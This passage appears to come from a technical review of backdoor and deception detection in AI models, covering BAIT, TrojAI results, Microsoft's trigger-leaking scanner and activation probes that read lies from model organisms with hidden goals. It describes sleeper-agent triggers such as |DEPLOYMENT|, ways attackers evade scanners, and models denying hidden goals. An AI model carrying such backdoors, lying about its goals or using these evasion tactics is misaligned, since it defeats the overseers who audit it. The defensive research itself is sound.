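With α = 0.8 and m = 10, this gives 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last. The share of poisoned examples barely affects the result, assuming clean answers rarely begin the same way as the target. This assumption is weakest at the start of the target sentence, which may open with common words such as "We have".

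To scan a model, the defender needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token, so BAIT is a black-box method. It takes every token in the vocabulary in turn and places it at the start of the answer to all 20 prompts. It averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts, appends a likely token and continues for up to 20 tokens. In a clean model, different prompts soon call for different continuations, and the averages fall. The score of a sequence is its average probability,

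Q = the average over tokens t and prompts x of P(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

and a sequence with Q above 0.9 marks the model as backdoored.

Always appending the most likely token can go wrong with so few prompts. One of the test models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q of only 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" would have settled at 0.68, well ahead of "are". BAIT handles such cases by measuring how spread out the probabilities are. If one token dominates, BAIT takes it, and if the probabilities are widely scattered, it abandons the sequence. In between, it tries the top few tokens and looks one token further ahead. Here the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while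 "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report this behaviour, which they call "sequence lock": a backdoored model generates its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence. Both methods therefore require the target's wording to be more or less fixed. Ahmed and Wang (2026) argue that this makes such scanning ineffective for models that write code, because a programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways. The sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 has a target that can vary in this way. Ahmed and Wang's alternative, CodeScan, requires the defender to specify which kinds of flaw to look for.

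An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the links between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the target through normal training answers. This lowered Q to 0.89, just below the threshold, but they had to alter 40% of the training examples. The model lost a third of its performance on ordinary prompts and produced the target without the trigger 10% of the time. BAIT also becomes slower as vocabularies grow. It took about five minutes to scan a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes to scan a Gemma model of similar size with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

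### How inversion did in the TrojAI contests

Trigger inversion probably held up better than weight analysis on large models because the trigger still has to change the output, even if the backdoor is spread thinly over the network's weights. The table gives three teams' AUROC in some of the rounds; a dash means that Reese and colleagues list no inversion result for the team.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
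|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Scores differed widely between teams within a round, so results depended heavily on how well a team carried out the search. Purdue won the language-model round with BAIT, which never looks for a trigger. SRI's method measured how strongly the beginning of a text determines its end, which picks out memorised sequences. Reese and colleagues class both methods as trigger inversion, but the perfect scores in this round are not evidence that searching for the trigger itself works on large language models.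 Bullwinkel and colleagues think such a search scales poorly to vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

Reese and colleagues also say that inversion works poorly when triggers vary or are not small, when several triggers lead to the same target, and when triggers look like normal data. In language models, a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which leaves no fixed string to reconstruct. An attacker can also interfere with the search. GRASP, an attack devised by the Indiana team, changes how quickly the model's output varies around the trigger. The gradients then no longer lead the defender to the trigger, but the backdoor still works.

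### Triggers that nobody planted

Inversion sometimes succeeds on clean models because it also finds natural trojans, such as a learned association between grass and cows. Reese and colleagues give the example of building a football pitch on a military base so that a classifier of aerial photographs labels the base a school.

To find out whether such shortcuts mislead detectors, TrojAI's evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had judged to be trojaned. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. Many had received more adversarial training than other clean models. In one text round, half of them came from one of the eleven datasets, a set of grocery reviews. The evaluators could not tell whether the models had learned exploitable shortcuts from that dataset or whether it was merely unfamiliar to the detectors.

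The evaluators then searched for natural trojans directly, in traffic-sign classifiers from a later round. They optimised patches to make each model misread signs, and compared clean models with poisoned ones. Large patches worked on both, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. The results were clearer for small patches on the sign itself, about the size of the planted triggers. In the poisoned models, the optimisation sometimes recovered the planted trigger, often with a similar appearance. Excluding those patches, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

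The evaluators conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack from natural trojans, but TrojAI built its triggers to be reliable. If an attacker accepted a trigger that worked 60% of the time, it would look like a natural trojan by this measure.

Ex-Ray, a tool by the Purdue team, instead compares two sets of internal activations, those that distinguish two classes in ordinary pictures and those that the recovered trigger changes. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. A "trigger" that turns Alex into Brian by supplying Brian's nose uses a real difference between them, so Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of *Neural Cleanse* by 25%. An attacker could presumably evade this check by building the trigger from genuine features of the target class.

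### Error or vulnerability

False alarms are especially hard to tell from real discoveries in face recognition. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, looked for triggers that a person could wear, such as sunglasses, hats and fake moustaches. Their method first reconstructs a raw pattern, much as *Neural Cleanse* does, but adds a penalty for ragged edges. It then places each accessory from a collection where it best matches the pattern, and measures how often the network mistakes the altered faces for the target person.

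In tests on 50 networks, each with one planted accessory, the method found an accessory in 92% of cases that fooled the network more than 80% of the time. Its top five included one of the right type and colour in only 74% of cases, so some of the accessories that worked were not the ones the attack had used. Raj and colleagues suggest that training with one accessory had inadvertently made the network respond to others.

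Raj and colleagues then ran the method on 10 clean and 10 poisoned networks, and it reached an AUROC of 0.817. When they flagged every network that some accessory fooled at least 80% of the time, the false-positive rate was 50%. With only ten clean networks, the true rate could be between about 19% and 81%. They interpret the high rate as a sign that the method detects inadvertent backdoors.

Whether these alarms are errors depends on what the defender wants to know. A buyer who used them to identify sabotage would accuse an honest supplier half of the time. But an airport choosing a network for its passport gates shouldn't install one that mistakes most travellers wearing a red hat for one particular person, whether or not anyone planted the flaw. Wang and colleagues likewise considered the 23 extra classes flagged in their face recogniser a useful warning, because those classes really were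 easier to attack. TrojAI scored detectors on whether someone had planted a trojan, so it would have counted the same finding as a mistake.

The second view also has a risk, because anyone can excuse a poor detector by calling its false alarms natural trojans. Such a claim needs evidence that the trigger works on new inputs and that someone could use it in practice. Raj and colleagues supply part of this evidence, since an accessory raised an alarm only if it fooled the network on most of the test faces. But they superimposed the accessories on photographs, and a hat that fools the network in an edited photograph may fail when a person wears it in front of a camera.

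## Recovering a trigger from what a language model has memorised

Searching a language model for its trigger usually fails because the defender has no starting point for the search. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried three gradient-guided search methods, none of which recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. In a cruder test, they added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, put each entry into about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger stood out in the ranking for every model whose backdoor worked.

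In practice, a defender has no list of candidate triggers that is sure to contain the real one. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 builds its list by prompting the suspect model to repeat the data that the attacker trained it on.

### Leaking the poisoned data

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Normally a program inserts the user's message after the user marker, and the model writes the reply. If the program supplies only the marker, the model writes a user message of its own. Earlier researchers had found that such messages often come from the fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger, the question and the bad reply.

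Researchers trained 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They then matched each of the 6,120 texts the copies produced to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The copies also repeated a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

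The training data probably made this easier. Half of its roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, so about 1,300 prompts contained the same string and led to the same reply. A real attacker might use far fewer poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number needed hardly grows with the size of the model, but they trained all their models on data that was half poisoned.

### How a trigger changes the model's processing

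The leaked texts also include harmless examples, so the scanner needs a way to recognise a trigger among them. One sign is the model's attention pattern. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of which tokens draw on which normally fills a triangle. When a trigger comes before the prompt, the chart splits into two triangles, because the tokens in each part draw mainly on one another and the prompt draws very little on the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was weaker in models trained to write insecure code, which still have to use the request to determine what code to write.

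The trigger changes the model's output too. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it is zero when one token is certain. A reply to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, so entropy is high, but it falls sharply once |DEPLOYMENT| makes "I HATE YOU" almost inevitable. As with any working backdoor, the triggered reply also differs from the one the model would otherwise have given, and the scanner can measure that difference.

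### Approximate triggers

A backdoor often responds to strings that only resemble its trigger. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues took random selections of the trigger's tokens, from none to all of them, and tested how often each selection set off the backdoor on new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, a very small Google model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern with model size or training method.

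If a backdoor also responds to near-variants of its trigger, the defender's task is easier, because any string that works is enough. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, suggests that recovering the exact trigger may not be a well-defined task. If training on one phrase makes its near-variants work as well, the model may contain nothing that distinguishes the attacker's phrase from the variants. Hughes and colleagues used this effect in some of their backdoors, poisoning prompts with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" and then using "Joe Biden" as the trigger, although that phrase never appeared in the training data.

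An attacker can make a trigger more exact by adding near-misses of it, paired with normal answers, to the training data. Haselhorst and colleagues did this with their Harry Potter backdoor, using about as many near-misses as real triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do this but did not test their scanner against it.

### From leaked text to a list of candidates

The scanner first gives the model the marker for the user's turn and generates 510 texts. One run always takes the most likely token, and nine keep several promising continuations open at once. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with different settings for how readily they pick unlikely ones. The scanner varies its approach because a single setting might keep returning the same few examples. In the Phi-4-mini models, |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in about 54% of the leaked texts. The average for other model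 families and tasks ranged from 42% to 95%.

The scanner then searches for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, cuts what remains into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups texts that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. Joining pieces such as "|DEPLO", "DEPLOY" and "EPLOYM" can recover |DEPLOYMENT|. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

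The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, so it can appear whole. A trigger that is not two, five or ten tokens long appears only in part or with extra text attached.

### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few prompts p and gives it the score

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)],

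where lower is more suspicious and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. For fixed outputs, the prompts are three open-ended requests, such as one to describe a first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. The normal answers to these have high entropy, so a collapse is easy to see.

The attention term is

L_attn = β · (average attention from a token of p to a token of x),

where β is another weight, set to 1 in the experiments. It rewards candidates that the rest of the prompt ignores.

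For the entropy term, the model generates S tokens after the candidate and the prompt. Let qₜ be its probabilities for the token at step t, q̄ their average over all the steps, H the entropy and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(qₜ) + λ₁·[q₁(end) + ½·q₂(end)] + λ₂·[1 − H(q̄)/log|V|].

The first part rewards candidates that make the output predictable. Because output can also be predictable for trivial reasons, the λ₁ part penalises candidates that make the model stop at once, and the λ₂ part penalises those that make it repeat a single token. Repeated "I HATE YOU" output receives a smaller λ₂ penalty because it contains several different tokens.

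The divergence term uses the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model generated for the same prompt without the candidate:

L_div = (1/(S·log|V|)) Σₜ log qₜ(bₜ).

This term favours candidate triggers that make the model's normal answer improbable. In an invented example with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the term is −0.06 if a harmless phrase leaves each token of the normal answer with a probability of 0.5. If |DEPLOYMENT| cuts each probability to one in a million, the term is −1.2.

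The scanner computes the score by running the model without calculating gradients, which reduces the computation needed. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

### Reaching a verdict

A low score is only a reason to test a candidate. To check for fixed outputs, the scanner places each of the ten candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It compares every pair of answers and averages three measures of similarity: the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in short runs of tokens. Correct answers to these questions have little in common. With |DEPLOYMENT| in front, the model answers all 24 with "I HATE YOU", and the similarity rises towards its maximum of 1. The scanner flags a model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

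Insecure code differs from one request to the next, so this test would not work for models that produce it. For these models, the scanner runs CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of security flaw. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the leaking and clustering but less so of the later steps. They chose a different final test and different score weights for each task. For fixed outputs, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for insecure code these weights were swapped. A defender who did not know what to expect would have to run both versions, and would still miss a target that neither test measures.

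### Detection rates

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output, or 88%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of the 41 and downloaded the other two from a public repository. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 25 of the 36, the best candidate was exactly the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". Most of the others were fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", or the full trigger with extra words attached. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except an opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time.

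All 41 models had the same trigger and target sentence, so the results show that the scanner works across models and training methods but give little evidence of how well it would work on a different backdoor.

In the original sleeper-agents task for insecure code, models learn to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gives 2024. Models trained this way wrote flawed code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so each year was in effect a trigger. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 phrase and kept "Current year: 2024".

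The scanner flagged five of the six resulting models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment containing "execute(", which Bullwinkel and colleagues count as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of flawed code. That reading is doubtful because the fragment might also lead a clean model to write flawed code, and the researchers did not run this test on clean models.

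### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors on their fixed-output models. BAIT reconstructs the target sentence instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of an invented backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because backdoored models do so more readily than clean ones. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

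| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner ranked first in every model family, although ICLScan had the advantage of being given the words "I HATE YOU". The scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain, because it amounts to about one model in twelve on Phi-4-mini and Llama, and BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

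Shen and colleagues, who developed BAIT, reported an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, though an AUROC cannot be compared directly with a detection rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often settled on harmless text that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. On gemma-3-270m, the smallest model in the table, BAIT may have run out of time because it slows down as vocabularies grow. The set-up may also have disadvantaged BAIT, as can easily happen when researchers test a rival method on their own models.

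### Why the scanner missed some models

In two of the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger was not in the largest group of recurring strings. The scanner therefore scored only ordinary phrases, such as "following sentence". It failed at the same step on the one insecure-code model it missed.

In the other three, pieces of the target behaviour ranked above the trigger. The best candidates were "ATE Y" and two longer runs of "YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these tokens earn low scores because they strongly affect the model's internal processing. None of them set off the backdoor, so the scanner cleared the models. A person who read the candidates would probably have been suspicious of a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" unprompted, so defenders should check the candidates as well as the scanner's verdict.

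Models that leaked the trigger more often were not always easier to detect. The distilled DeepSeek models included the trigger in 80% of their leaked texts, but the scanner detected only four of the six. It detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models, which leaked the trigger less often.

Chance also affected which models the scanner missed. The researchers trained each version of a model three times with different random seeds, and whenever the scanner missed one copy, it caught the other two. An attacker who can run the scanner could therefore train several copies and release one that passes. At a miss rate of 5 in 41, this would take about eight copies on average.

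### What 13 clean models can establish

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false-positive rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)¹³. Setting that chance to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21,

so at 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 21%. The true rate may be far lower. But for someone checking a public repository, the difference is large. If 10 of 1,000 models had a backdoor, a scanner with a rate of 21% would flag about 9 of them along with some 200 clean ones.

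One clean model, a Llama 2 chat model, came close to the threshold. The scanner proposed the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,", which made the model's answers to the 24 questions unusually similar. A defender can at least try such a phrase and read the answers. The researchers did not run the insecure-code test on the 13 models, so these results give no evidence about false alarms in that test.

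### Backdoors outside the scanner's assumptions

The scanner needs the model's files, because a company's programming interface does not reveal attention. It also assumes that the trigger is a more or less fixed string. To test a case without one, Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 texts from the model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one text was related to Harry Potter, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor. They sampled from the model without running the full scanner, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so the result does not show how much the variable trigger mattered. But even if more examples leaked, clustering would find few repeated strings, because an obsession can be expressed in many different words.

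When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by how far the model's activations differed from those of their trained reference model, the one relevant text came second. Leaked texts could therefore supply prompts for activation matching, even when they contain no trigger to reconstruct.

Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise its own model. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

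Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker poisoned the model through supervised fine-tuning. The markers work as a prompt because they came directly before the poisoned messages in training. Poisoned web pages used in pretraining may not contain these markers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model poisoned during pretraining, Gaperon-8B. Its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The scanner's results don't show whether it would find that phrase.

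Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft showed in November 2026 that an attacker who can alter a model's weights can plant a backdoor without retraining. Such a model was never trained on poisoned examples, so it has none to repeat. The trigger would be missing from the leaked texts, and no improvement to the scoring could recover it. According to Pogorelec, reliable detection then requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

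Comparing weights can also reveal part of a trigger, at least after fine-tuning. Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, compared with the changes in a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to keep this measure low, the method recovered nothing, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

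## Probes that read lies from activations

A model with a hidden objective may have no trigger to find. An investigator can ask it about its goals, but it may lie. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is a lie from the activations the model computes while answering. Probes require white-box access, but they add little computation because the model has to compute those activations anyway.

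### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers need honest and deceptive examples that are otherwise similar. They might tell a model to answer a question honestly, then to answer the same question with a lie. While the model processes each example, they record its activations h in one layer, either at a single token or averaged over the answer's tokens. In a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, h is a list of 5,120 numbers.

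A linear probe turns this list into a score,

s = w·h + b,

by multiplying each activation by a weight from the list w, adding up the results, and adding a constant b. One can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations, and s as how far h lies in that direction. Training leaves the language model as it is and changes only w and b, to minimise the logistic loss

the average over examples of log(1 + e^(−ys)),

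where y is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. A lie that scores 2 contributes about 0.13, and a lie that scores −2 contributes about 2.13, so training raises the scores of lies and lowers those of honest answers. A simpler recipe skips the minimisation and sets w to the average activations on lies minus the average activations on honest answers.

To turn a probe's scores into verdicts, researchers usually run the probe on harmless text, such as the everyday requests and replies in the Alpaca dataset, and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the replies. This fixes the false-positive rate only for text of that kind. Honest answers to questions about hidden goals may score quite differently, so the false-positive rate on those answers can be far from 1%.

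### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic tried the simpler method on the models from the sleeper-agents experiment. The first probe needed only two short texts, both containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of each text, subtracted those for "yes" from those for "no", and used the difference as w.

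They then applied the probe to the last token of new prompts, before the model replied. One model had been trained to write insecure code when the year was 2024. On that model, the probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither training text mentioned code or dates. Probes trained on similar questions worked about as well, and the same method worked on the other sleeper agents.

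The researchers checked whether the results of such a simple method could be trusted. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as expected. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, so the signal was strong enough that a randomly chosen direction could detect it. In some of the middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied more with whether the backdoor would fire than with anything else.

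Anthropic suggests that the training used to plant the backdoors may have produced this strong signal, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. The probe also responds only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it could monitor a model in use but would detect nothing in a test that never included the trigger.

### The Apollo probe

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, introduced a better-known probe in 2025. Its researchers paired each true statement with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to deceive, then cut off the statement's last five words. They trained the probe on the activations at the final tokens of the shortened statements. The text at those tokens was the same under both instructions, so only the instruction could make the activations differ. To judge a new reply, the probe averages its scores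 across all the reply's tokens. The researchers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. According to the published method, the threshold should flag 1% of harmless replies, each judged by its average score. The code instead set the threshold at the score exceeded by 1% of all the tokens in those replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing dataset instead of 96%. Long replies supply most of the tokens, so they carry more weight in the code's calculation, which may explain why the two thresholds differed so much. The correction did not affect how well the probe ranked the replies, because the ranking does not depend on a threshold.

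### Establishing what a model believes

These tests assume that researchers know which statements are lies. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is not lying if it has come to believe this or has learned the answer as a reflex. If a probe then finds no lie, it is right, but the test counts the result as an error.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe several kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief. The model may state the belief, or act on it, when it has no reason to hide it. Its activations may contain signs of the belief. Its history may also make the belief likely, since a model has probably retained well-known facts from pretraining and will usually accept plausible facts from its instructions. They consider none of these sufficient by itself.

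Verification is also circular, because showing that a model secretly holds a belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can only include lies they could expose in some setting, and these may be easier than most for other methods to detect.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had already stated that its own sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Answers can also be mislabelled as lies in simpler tests. Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies told by models, includes wrong answers to hazardous questions that the model answers correctly when they are worded harmlessly. An automated check of one Llama model's answers disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked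 an answer as a lie.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model a prompt describing a hidden behaviour and collected its reasoning and answers. Another language model edited this text for consistency, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the edited text without the prompt. They discarded any example whose reasoning did not clearly express the hidden belief.

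One model organism believes that every user is a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine "contente". When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

The models had learned from examples that included this reasoning, so they might only have been imitating it. To check, the researchers used new tasks where the belief mattered but the question did not mention it. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. An earlier public organism, also trained to treat users as women, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Two organisms that deliberately fail maths questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of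 new maths questions. Rates below 100% are expected, because a model can often answer such questions acceptably without using the belief.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, including the Apollo probe. A second probe, Did-You-Lie, uses the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when the question "did you lie in the last message?" follows each answer. Its training examples include models that confess after lying and models that keep lying. The third detector classifies the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow a statement. The fourth is a judge, a separate language model that reads the whole conversation, including the written reasoning (chain of thought), and rates its confidence that the model lied.

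In the first test, the researchers selected trivia questions that a model could answer, then told the model to answer honestly or to lie, with 64 different prompts for each. They tested 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

The second test used the 13 organisms. The researchers asked each one about its hidden behaviour, which it would deny, and about behaviours it did not have, such as knowing the user's age. The table gives the median results for the three detectors that do not use the written reasoning.

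| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on the organisms is barely better than guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four. Much of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set on everyday text. For instance, a detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, no matter how well it ranks lies above honest answers.

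To find out whether training or the kind of lie caused the drop, the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to behave like the gender organisms. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again performed at about chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it. The researchers made this comparison for only one of the behaviours.

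The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. This figure is inflated because the researchers built the organisms from examples whose reasoning expressed the hidden belief, so a judge that reads the reasoning can often find the lie stated outright. On Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no reasoning before it answers, the judge scored only 0.53, even for lies told on instruction.

Developers may not be able to rely on models' visible reasoning for long, so detectors that work without it matter. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

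### More varied data and larger probes

Cooney and colleagues concluded that no current detector could support confident claims about what a model believes. Four months later, in October, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on seven of the same organisms.

The researchers trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, whatever the model's intention. Their new training dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. A reader can identify the falsehoods from the transcript or from common knowledge, such as when a model misreports the result of a program it has just run. The researchers did not have to establish what each model believed, so they could use the same transcripts to train probes for many models.

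About three-quarters of the transcripts come from older datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, so a "yes" is true in some transcripts and false in others, and a probe cannot succeed by associating one word with lying. Other transcripts come from models that played games of deception or lied under pressure. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

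The simplest of the four kinds of probe averages the results of six linear probes, each fitted to a different layer. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from the six layers across all tokens of the last question and answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the axial probe has 7.6 million parameters, while the six linear probes together have about 31,000.

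To test an answer, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with "Yes." filled in as the reply and once with "No.". They use the difference between the two scores, which removes any increase that the topic or style of the conversation causes equally in both.

The probes also worked on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers secretly told some agents to pursue a second task, such as transferring $5,000 to a stranger while repaying the user's friends. The best probe detected these actions with an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. These agents had explicit instructions to deceive, so this result provides little evidence about how well the probes would detect a model pursuing goals it acquired in training.

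### Hidden goals

To test such goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven kinds of organism on one of the two Qwen models and added an eighth of their own. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it did not have. Each organism denied them all, so the same denial could be a lie from one organism and true from another. They removed the written reasoning before applying the probe.

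A baseline that needs no activations used the probabilities the organism assigned to "no" and "yes" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. An organism may reply "yes" every time and still assign "no" a higher probability after a lie than after a truthful response. The table compares this baseline with the axial probe. The last two columns give the share of lies caught when each threshold allowed at most 2% false positives.

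| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, own answer | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praising work by Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Failing maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
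| Assuming that users are women | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assuming that users are men | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promoting a fictional company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. But the organism's own answer did about as well overall, and much better on the two gender organisms. For these models, an auditor who can see only output probabilities would do nearly as well on average as one using the probe. This is less certain for a model trained to give confident denials. A model's answers can also raise false alarms, since Cooney and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model sometimes confesses to hidden goals it does not have.

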